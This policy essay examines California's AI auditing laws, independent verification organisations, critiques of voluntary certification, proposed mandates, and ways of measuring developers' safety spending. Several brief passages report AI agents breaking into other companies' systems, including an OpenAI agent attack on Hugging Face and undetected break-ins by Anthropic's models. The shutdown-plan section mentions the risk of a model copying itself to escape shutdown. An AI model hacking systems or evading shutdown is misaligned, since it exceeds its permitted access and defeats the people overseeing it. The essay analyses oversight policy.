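The law creates a voluntary tier of IVOs. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and remains independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes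 in its funding or governance.

This is closer to accreditation than certification. California will approve the assessors, but the law does not create a certificate for developers, set a standard they must meet or require annual audits. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO could issue its own certificates, but the state expressly declines to endorse any AI system or model.

The legal advantage is also much smaller than Ball's. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital example, a court could consider the audit with the other evidence, and the developer could still lose. The clause does not require the developer to have passed the audit. The hospital might even use the report against the developer if the auditors found a weakness that the developer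 failed to repair.

Courts deciding whether a company was careful can generally consider whether it followed industry standards, so the new clause may change little. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Until judges apply the clause, developers cannot reliably estimate its value.

### The auditor registry and its dates

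A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. It applies to "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors who perform these audits will have to register, whether or not they want to become IVOs.

Registration mainly requires disclosure. Auditors must list their qualifications, describe their procedures and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. Their reports must give the scope and results of each audit, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and identify important gaps in the information or access they received. They must keep supporting records for at least ten years. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

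The law also limits conflicts of interest. Auditors cannot evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company as soon as that work was finished. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

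The two laws do not fit together perfectly. SB 813 defines IVOs as a type of AI auditor, and defines AI auditors as people or organisations that conduct covered audits. But it also says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. An IVO might therefore spend its time on voluntary safety work, such as testing whether criminals could misuse a model, and the agency will have to clarify how that work fits the definitions. (Whether an audit of legal compliance should count as extra safety work is a separate question.)

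Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward on 18 September 2026 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop offering covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

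Mondaq's commentary gives both May and December 2027 for the registry, but the order sets the May deadline only for the IVO rules. Auditors should therefore be able to register voluntarily for about a year before registration becomes mandatory. The order also called for the agency to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether the state should go further, for example by requiring large frontier developers to host IVOs in their laboratories, which would make part of the scheme compulsory.

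### Customers, insurers and investors

Because California offers so little legal protection, most of the incentive to seek an audit will have to come from the market. Ball expects certification to matter especially to developers that want to automate office work for large companies in regulated industries. He thinks a good reputation with these customers may be worth far more to a developer than avoiding an ordinary government fine.

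A shared certificate can also save money. Suppose 200 banks would each spend $50,000 checking the same model, or $10 million in total. If they trusted a single $2 million audit enough to drop most of their own checks, both they and the developer could benefit. This saving doesn't depend on the audit making the model safer, so widespread demand for certificates would not be evidence that they reduce risk.

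Customers care most about harms that affect them. A bank has good reason to demand protection against data leaks and bad financial advice, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. A certificate could help by requiring both kinds of protection, so that the bank's demand for a secure chatbot would also encourage the developer to protect outsiders. This would work only if customers accepted the whole standard rather than asking for a cheaper certificate that covered only their own concerns.

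Governments could be more demanding buyers because they have reason to care about the wider public. An agency could accept bids only from certified developers or give their bids extra points. California already has guidelines for buying AI, and in March 2026 Newsom ordered his administration to ensure that its purchases protect civil rights. But neither SB 813 nor the September order gives developers a purchasing advantage for hiring an IVO. The state could add such an advantage without changing the liability of developers that don't hire one.

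Insurers could charge certified developers lower premiums. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, argued in a statement published by the Linux Foundation (2026) that credible shared criteria make AI systems easier to insure because they help underwriters price the risk. An insurer might, for example, reduce a certified developer's annual premium from $5 million to $4 million. If certified developers made just as many claims as uncertified ones, the insurer would lose money on the discount and have good reason to withdraw it. Insurers therefore have a direct interest in whether a certificate predicts harm.

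Experience with cybersecurity insurance gives this argument some support. Thomas reports that insurers have reduced their customers' risk in the past several years, after decades of failure. Most of the improvement came from basic precautions, such as installing software updates promptly and using more than one method to confirm a user's identity. Insurers may likewise be able to get AI companies to adopt well-understood precautions, but this record gives less reason to expect them to identify the best safeguards for a new frontier model.

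Catastrophes are even harder to insure. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is covered for $750 million to $2 billion. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has limited reason to care whether an accident would cause $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. A legal safe harbour would weaken this incentive further, because a developer needs less insurance against claims that victims cannot bring.

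Investors may also pay attention to audits. Mondaq's commentary advises them to ask whether a company has commissioned one, what the auditors found and how the company responded. These questions are more useful than asking for a certificate, because an audit that uncovers serious problems may do more good than one that finds nothing.

### What the ISO standards cover

Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system rather than any particular product. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide how to deal with those risks, review whether its procedures work and correct any problems the review finds.

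The standard lists possible controls, but an organisation can leave some out if it explains why they do not apply. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate will cover, so buyers need to check the stated scope. For example, a certificate for a company's customer-service products would provide no assurance about an unreleased model in its research department.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify that a model is safe. It sets no limit on how much a model may help someone plan a cyberattack, and no minimum protection against theft of the model. An auditor might ask whether a developer has a process for assessing these risks but not repeat the developer's tests.

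ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for the bodies that audit and certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements, such as for auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. Customers can use it to judge whether a certification body is qualified, but it adds no safety requirements for developers.

Some of this work may be useful in California. SB 813 directs the agency to reduce duplication by accepting existing audits that meet its own requirements, where practicable. Mondaq's commentary says this could save money for organisations already audited under ISO/IEC 42001, although they would need to check for gaps. For a frontier developer, the gaps could include most of the technical testing.

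### Who is writing standards for frontier developers

Several groups are trying to write more specific standards. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit best known for supporting open-source software, launched the Appia Foundation to turn general international standards into criteria that auditors can check. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and other companies that use or sell AI, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

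Appia plans separate modules for different parts of an AI system. A model developer could show that its model meets the relevant modules, and a company that builds a medical chatbot with that model could reuse the evidence and test only its own work. This should reduce costs, but a model that behaves safely alone may become dangerous once another company connects it to patient records or lets it send messages. The specifications will need to define when the original evidence no longer applies.

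OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia so that outside assessors could produce clearer and more reusable evidence. It also lists what OpenAI thinks a report on a frontier model should increasingly disclose: which system the assessors tested, what tools the model could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These details would help a reader recognise when assessors had tested an outdated model or stopped too soon, but would not establish how good a result has to be before the developer should release the model.

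Appia's first announcement covered everyday uses of AI more than catastrophes. Its executive director, Craig Shank, said people should be able to trust decisions such as those about loans, schools and jobs. In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, an American standards group, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a separate framework for managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the work will address dangers such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats.

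Developers need to take part in this work because they know the most about how their systems operate. But Hadfield and Clark's objection to industry standards applies here too. If Google and OpenAI help decide both how auditors test a model and what result is good enough, they will be making a public decision about acceptable risk. Hadfield and Clark would leave that decision to governments and let private organisations compete over the testing methods.

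Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a single standards body for new frontier models instead, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. Thomas had proposed a similar body in April, starting from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most leading developers. But brokerage firms have to join FINRA, and Thomas would make membership compulsory for large AI developers too, because a voluntary body cannot stop competitors from staying out and spending less on safety.

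## The case against relying on voluntary certificates

A voluntary scheme that every developer joined would still be of little use if its certificates stopped reflecting how dangerous the models were. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that a market in private auditors would tend to produce this result. Scholl is criticising Fathom's plan for licensed IVOs, which, like Ball's, offers partial protection from lawsuits to developers that opt in.

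### Why certificates might drift away from risk

Scholl's first concern is that the developer pays the IVO. The developer also decides whether to join and which IVO to hire, and it wants as little oversight as possible. An IVO that spends three months looking for unusual dangers will cost more and delay the launch, so the developer has reason to prefer one that finishes in three weeks. Scholl therefore expects IVOs to check the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and cost.

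In some industries, customers would object to a company that did the minimum on safety. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But Scholl suggests that some buyers of AI might like a developer that does the minimum, since they would assume it was concentrating on useful features. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyers.

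The remaining safeguard is the threat of losing a licence, and Scholl doubts that such threats work. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, but governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because they worry about having too few. Scholl also points out that Fathom dropped part of Hadfield and Clark's design, in which a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Without that power, an IVO can punish a developer only by giving up that developer's fees.

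The threat of losing its licence may not deter an IVO from leniency if only an accident would expose it. To take invented figures, suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract if it insisted on a thorough test. If it is lenient, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an accident will expose it and cost it a licence worth $100 million. Leniency then costs the IVO an average of $2 million a year but preserves $10 million in income. If officials repeated some of its tests and so raised the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, leniency would cost an average of $20 million a year, more than the contract is worth. Scholl's argument is therefore much stronger for rare catastrophes than for failures that officials can find by repeating a test.

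### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Scholl's main precedent is the financial crash of 2008. Banks had bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them, with AAA as the safest grade. If an employee at one agency thought a package did not deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more lenient competitor. The ratings stopped matching the risks, even though the government had certified the agencies. Scholl argues that the agencies had no reason to behave differently, because the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

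IVOs would have the same kind of customer and the same delay before anyone discovered their mistakes. Evaluators already depend on developers in other ways. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as The Next Web reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Neither fact shows that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator may need a developer's goodwill even when it charges no fee.

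The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bank could try a different agency for each package of loans, whereas under Ball's plan a developer would answer to one private body for the whole company, and people would notice if it switched just after a bad review. The shared loss of protection in Ball's plan would give careful developers some reason to avoid lax bodies. But there are very few frontier developers, and an IVO with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

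A lenient certificate is also only worth seeking if it brings a large reward. Developers have little reason to shop around in California, where an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. A full safe harbour would attract more developers, but it would also give them more reason to look for the most lenient IVO. Supporters of voluntary certification cannot easily avoid this trade-off, because the same reward has both effects.

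Mistakes about AI may be harder to detect than mistakes about mortgages. A commenter on Scholl's article noted that the rating agencies could at least read all the loan records, while an auditor can inspect only part of what happens inside a model. But some failures appear fairly quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came to light within weeks, so a regulator could have penalised a careless IVO much sooner than the rating agencies faced penalties. For a danger such as help with a biological weapon, there may be no such warning.

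Scholl says one proposed remedy for the rating agencies was to assign them to banks at random. Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but he thinks it would also destroy the competition that Fathom expects to improve safety testing. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to developers choosing and paying IVOs, and proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a better reason to be strict, though only up to the limit of the policy.

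### Developers that stay out

An opt-in scheme cannot bind a developer that does not join. Joining is most burdensome for developers with the most to fix, so those that most need scrutiny have the least incentive to accept it. In some industries, however, it is the weaker firms that have sought certificates. Staying out also does not prove that a developer's safety is poor. Anthropic, for example, was not among the Appia Foundation's initial members, yet it has called for outside evaluators.

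Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the hacking incidents of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the OpenAI attack. Nobody detected two of the three break-ins by Anthropic's models when they happened, and the company found them months later by reviewing its records. A voluntary scheme would not have obliged a developer that hadn't joined to look for such break-ins or disclose them.

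### Legal benefits that arrive before the evidence

Developers would receive legal protection as soon as an IVO certified them, but it could take decades to learn whether certification prevents catastrophes. Suppose certification halves a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over ten years, five certified developers would cause an average of half a catastrophe, and five uncertified developers an average of one. Even the uncertified group would have more than a one-in-three chance of causing none. Courts would therefore have favoured certified developers for a decade without knowing whether certification reduced the risk.

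Freedman and Hadfield themselves write that the public cannot know whether today's testing methods are sufficient. That is a good reason to involve independent experts, but also a reason to delay any large legal reward. Connecticut's pilot is cautious. AI Frontiers reports that it allows up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely. Common failures, such as data leaks, could show fairly soon whether those certificates are reliable.

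### What California's report recommends

On 18 November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which proposes mandatory standards instead. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), its central recommendation is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent verifiers should check compliance while companies train, develop and deploy their models.

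According to CalMatters, the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests, more tentatively, that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, which would address Scholl's main complaint. Without such assignment, California could make audits compulsory and still let each developer choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

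Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says verifiers would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. Companies would have to prove that they complied. If one could not, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. By contrast, a developer that fails to earn a voluntary certificate can carry on without it.

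The emergency powers would go further. Each large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, including a search for ways the shutdown could fail, such as a model copying itself elsewhere. The state could order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the developer had not acted. It could also limit how much computing power a company used for AI research done by AI systems. Developers would have 48 hours rather than 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

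These are only recommendations. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. But all pending bills expired when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and by 2 December the legislature had passed none of the recommendations. It planned to meet briefly on 7 December, then break until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would take office. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thought a special session in December was unlikely.

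An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. A two-thirds vote in both houses could make it effective immediately. A special session would require only a simple majority, but the law would not take effect until about three months after the session ended. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He also mentioned standards and independent verification when he welcomed the report, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the limit on AI research by AI systems.

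The history of these ideas gives some support to the view that mandates are politically difficult. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He changed his position only after AI agents had attacked other companies. Wiblin also says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth, so a mandate passed in a hurry could produce shallow audits.

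### The objection that state rules come too soon

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It objected that the bills would create a California-specific system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, and warned that this could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI supported both bills but also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

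Separate state audit requirements could become expensive. If four states each required their own $2 million audit, a developer would pay $8 million for largely the same tests. If the other three states let the developer reuse evidence from the first audit for three-quarters of each later one, the total would fall to $3.5 million. Duplicate audits would also take up the time of scarce evaluators, who could otherwise examine another developer or test the first one more thoroughly. These are strong reasons for states to share evidence, and for a single federal standard if Congress can agree on one.

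The argument is weaker against SB 813, which sets no safety standard and tells the state to accept suitable existing audits where practicable. It is stronger against the November recommendations, which would have California write its own baseline, though with reference to national and international standards. Waiting for an international standard also has a drawback, because a developer can release several more powerful models before committees finish it.

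### How Freedman and Hadfield answer

Scholl quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, as arguing that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not protected them from politics. He is right that good evidence does not settle political disputes, but legislators would still be better off with test results that did not come from the developer.

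Fathom has also stopped defending voluntary participation for the most serious risks. In June 2026 its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* said the stakes were too high "to leave participation optional" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Fathom would keep a voluntary system for other harms to people and property, and accepts that a competitive market suits that system better than the compulsory one. It also criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors. Much of the remaining disagreement with Scholl is therefore about ordinary harms, for which evidence appears sooner and customers have more reason to care.

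Freedman and Hadfield took a similar view that August, writing that a system based on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system". They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. They expect it to build expertise outside the laboratories and give insurers independent evidence about catastrophic risk. The bill would address the problem of companies opting out of voluntary certification, but AI Frontiers describes developers as typically choosing and paying their IVOs under this and similar plans, so Scholl's argument about competition would still apply. Freedman and Hadfield also compare IVOs to the auditors of public companies, which Scholl cites as an example of how such a system fails.

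Hadfield's original plan with Clark was compulsory too, so her work on the California report is less of a reversal than it may appear. Her position may have changed on who chooses the private regulator. If the state chose, there would be less of the competition that she and Clark relied on, although the state could preserve some by giving more work to verifiers that found flaws others had missed. Officials would then need to know which verifiers were good, and Hadfield and Clark turned to markets partly because governments lack that technical knowledge.

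### Evidence that could change minds

Officials could test Scholl's prediction by giving IVOs models with planted flaws. Developers would choose some of the IVOs, and the rest would be assigned at random. If both groups found about as many flaws, his case for taking the choice away from developers would be much weaker. If the IVOs chosen by developers missed more flaws, or if developers regularly changed IVOs after a critical report, supporters of a competitive market would have good reason to accept assignment. Experiments with auditors in other industries have already compared similar arrangements.

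The case for mandates would be weaker if compulsory audits found no more problems than voluntary ones, or if a shortage of evaluators made those audits a formality. The Business Software Alliance's objection would be much weaker if states routinely accepted one another's audits at little extra cost. Connecticut could provide some of the first evidence on participation by publishing which companies applied to its pilot, which ones the IVOs refused, and whether any of those refused later got a certificate from another IVO.

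## Counting what developers spend and do on safety

Many of a developer's activities serve several purposes, so it is hard to decide which count as safety work. For example, OpenAI's alignment researchers built their approach partly on training models with human feedback, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. This can stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. An accountant could reasonably book the cost as safety, product quality or capability.

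### Activities with more than one purpose

Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers, can be hard to classify because it has uses beyond safety. A developer might use it to find out whether a model is deceiving people. The same knowledge could also help the developer improve the product, by showing why the model keeps failing at some task, or design a more powerful successor.

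Outside security testing is just as mixed. Testers protect the public when they find a way to make a model help with a cyberattack. When they find that it leaks one customer's files to another, they mainly help the developer fix a product it had already promised to keep secure. A test of how well the model can break into computers also measures its capability, which the developer may advertise.

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them reduces the risk to everyone else. But they are also among the developer's most valuable trade secrets, so even a developer that cared only about profit would pay for a good deal of protection.

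Existing proposals differ on what counts as safety work. Haykel's tax credit covers eight research areas, one of which, alignment, could include a lot of training with human feedback. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers partly on a survey that asks them to distinguish immediate product safety from fundamental research when they describe their safety teams. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) has the strictest definition. It deals with laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power, and it would let a developer exclude an activity from a model's total cost or compute only if the activity's sole purpose is to reduce risks to society and it does not make the model more capable.

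| Activity | Haykel's research areas | Future of Life Institute's question on safety teams | Casper and colleagues' exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Possibly, as alignment | Product safety | No, though training it to refuse criminal requests qualifies |
| Interpretability research | Yes, as transparency | Fundamental research | Only if it does not improve capability |
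| Outside security testing | Possibly, if it counts as research | Covered by separate questions | Yes, for national security risks |
| Protecting model weights | Yes for developing new protections, less clearly for running them | Not among the topics listed | Not addressed |

A broad definition would pay for improvements that customers already demand. Under the strict one, a discovery that made models both safer and more capable would earn nothing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean division and that companies sometimes present capability work as safety. They would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. (Measuring results instead of activities does not avoid the problem, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable.)

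### Money, computing power and shared costs

Casper and colleagues wrote their rules for regulation rather than rewards, but both tempt developers to call ordinary work safety work. Doing so helps a developer near a regulatory threshold because exempt work doesn't count toward its total, and it also increases the tax credit a developer can claim.

Their basic rule is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions of the model and data preparation. As an example of undercounting, they cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to train V3. A safety credit would give developers the opposite incentive, to include too much. A developer that spent $2 million on a security test could argue that the test also required the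 model, which may have cost $200 million to train. Few officials would accept the training as a safety cost, but they would also have to decide whether to count the testers' computing time, the engineers who prepared the model, and a share of the data centre.

The way shared costs are counted can greatly change how much safety spending a developer claims. In an invented example, a developer spends $30 million a year on a security system that protects model weights, customer data and source code. It could claim the full $30 million, a third of it because the system protects three things, or only the $4 million it would save by dropping the controls that exist solely for the weights. A 25 per cent credit would then pay $7.5 million, $2.5 million or $1 million. If officials adopted Casper and colleagues' strict test and refused any cost with a second purpose, they might pay nothing for the shared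 system.

It also matters whether safety work is measured in money or computing power. Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people is expensive but needs no computing power, whereas machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. Similarly, in safety testing, one developer might hire experts to attack its model by hand while another runs millions of automated attacks. A credit based on computing power would favour the second developer even if the experts found more flaws. Casper and colleagues want regulators to set separate thresholds for cost and computing power, so that a developer cannot avoid them by shifting from one to the other.

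The paper also proposes letting developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as financial accountants do, provided they document them. Regulators would revise the standards perhaps every three or six months. These rules would be sensible for a tax credit too. But the paper excludes human labour from development costs, which a research tax credit could hardly do, because researchers' salaries are one of the most obvious things for it to cover.

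### Counting people

Counting safety staff avoids some of these problems but creates others. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research topics without saying how many people worked on them.

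Even Z.ai's number is hard to interpret. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded 20 to 30 technical safety staff across the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training comes after a model has learned from its main body of data, and includes training with human feedback.) The 2026 answer covered a single "Safety Center". Z.ai may have halved its safety staff, or it may have counted different people.

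Team names can mislead as well. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, and later moved its seven employees to other teams. A count by team name would show a loss of seven people, although some of them may have continued similar work elsewhere. Departures from the company are clearer evidence, but outsiders often learn about them from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated its researchers on catastrophic risk. Co-founder John Schulman was among those who left.

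Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks "appropriate" staff, money and computing power. The code leaves each company a lot of room to decide what is appropriate and gives outsiders no figure to compare.

### The missing figures on spending

No frontier developer appears to have published a total for its own safety spending in 2025 or 2026. The Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose even what they spend on protecting model weights. OpenAI came closest to a disclosure in the institute's 2026 survey, where it described the plans of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", and said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI also mentioned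 a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health. None of these figures shows how OpenAI divides its own budget between safety and capability.

This makes it hard to support Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's claim that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in capability than in safety. Their claim may well be true only under a narrow definition of safety. Haykel says only that developers spend "substantially more" on capability and gives no ratio.

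Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year. If only its $25 million of interpretability and other fundamental research counts as safety, it spends 199 times as much on everything else. Counting another $175 million for outside testing and weight protection reduces the ratio to 24, and counting a further $300 million for training with human feedback reduces it to 9, even though the developer's activities are the same in each case. "Everything else" also includes running the model for customers, which is neither safety work nor research into more powerful models. A legislator who wanted to use such a ratio to set a credit rate would need to know how the developer had classified these costs.

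### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few safety promises with a number in it. It was setting up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to the effort over four years. OpenAI called the team its main bet on the problem and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Most of the company's existing alignment team joined Superalignment, so part of the effort was not new.

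OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. His half-dozen anonymous sources said the company budgeted far less for the team each quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

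Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 per cent seems to come from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor covered the investigation on 6 April in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and Arbel repeated the figure in AI Frontiers two weeks later. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. The same numbers appear in Kahn's article, but only as an example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the commitment. The investigation was published almost two years after the team closed, and no company accounts are available to confirm the figure.

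How badly OpenAI fell short also depends on what it had promised. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth. Suppose, using an invented number of chips, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 by July 2023 and the team received 1,000 to 2,000 of them. If the promise was 20 per cent each year, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised. If it was 5 per cent a year, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths. Under the third schedule, OpenAI had delivered everything it owed so far.

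That last defence is weak, because the company closed the team before the large final instalment could arrive. It isn't impossible, though, because OpenAI dedicated the computing power to a research problem rather than to a single team, and could have counted work done elsewhere. The 1 to 2 per cent might also be a share of all the chips OpenAI had by 2024, rather than of those it had secured by July 2023. If the company had doubled its supply between those dates, 2,000 chips would be 2 per cent of the old total but only 1 per cent of the new one. An old chip also does fewer calculations per hour than a new one, so even an exact count of chips would overstate what the team received.

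An outsider checking the promise would have needed the July 2023 total, the schedule, a list of the teams whose work counted, and records of how much computing power they used. Employees knew some of this, but they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares in the company if they criticised it. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork.)

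### Scoring developers from public evidence

Researchers who cannot see companies' budgets have scored what the companies publish instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models or set up a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

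The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored nothing. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports.)

A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security details private. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because several made no such models and received the points automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents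 the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the commitments were too vaguely worded to support a stricter rule.

OpenAI ranked first, and it earned the point for advancing AI safety research at the end of the year in which it disbanded Superalignment. The researchers had excluded leaks and press reports, so Kahn's article could not affect the score. This rule treats companies evenly because each controls what it publishes, but a credit based on such scores would reward good documentation and could go to a company that had broken a promise about resources.

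The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses a wider range of evidence. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collected company documents, test results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

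| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems.

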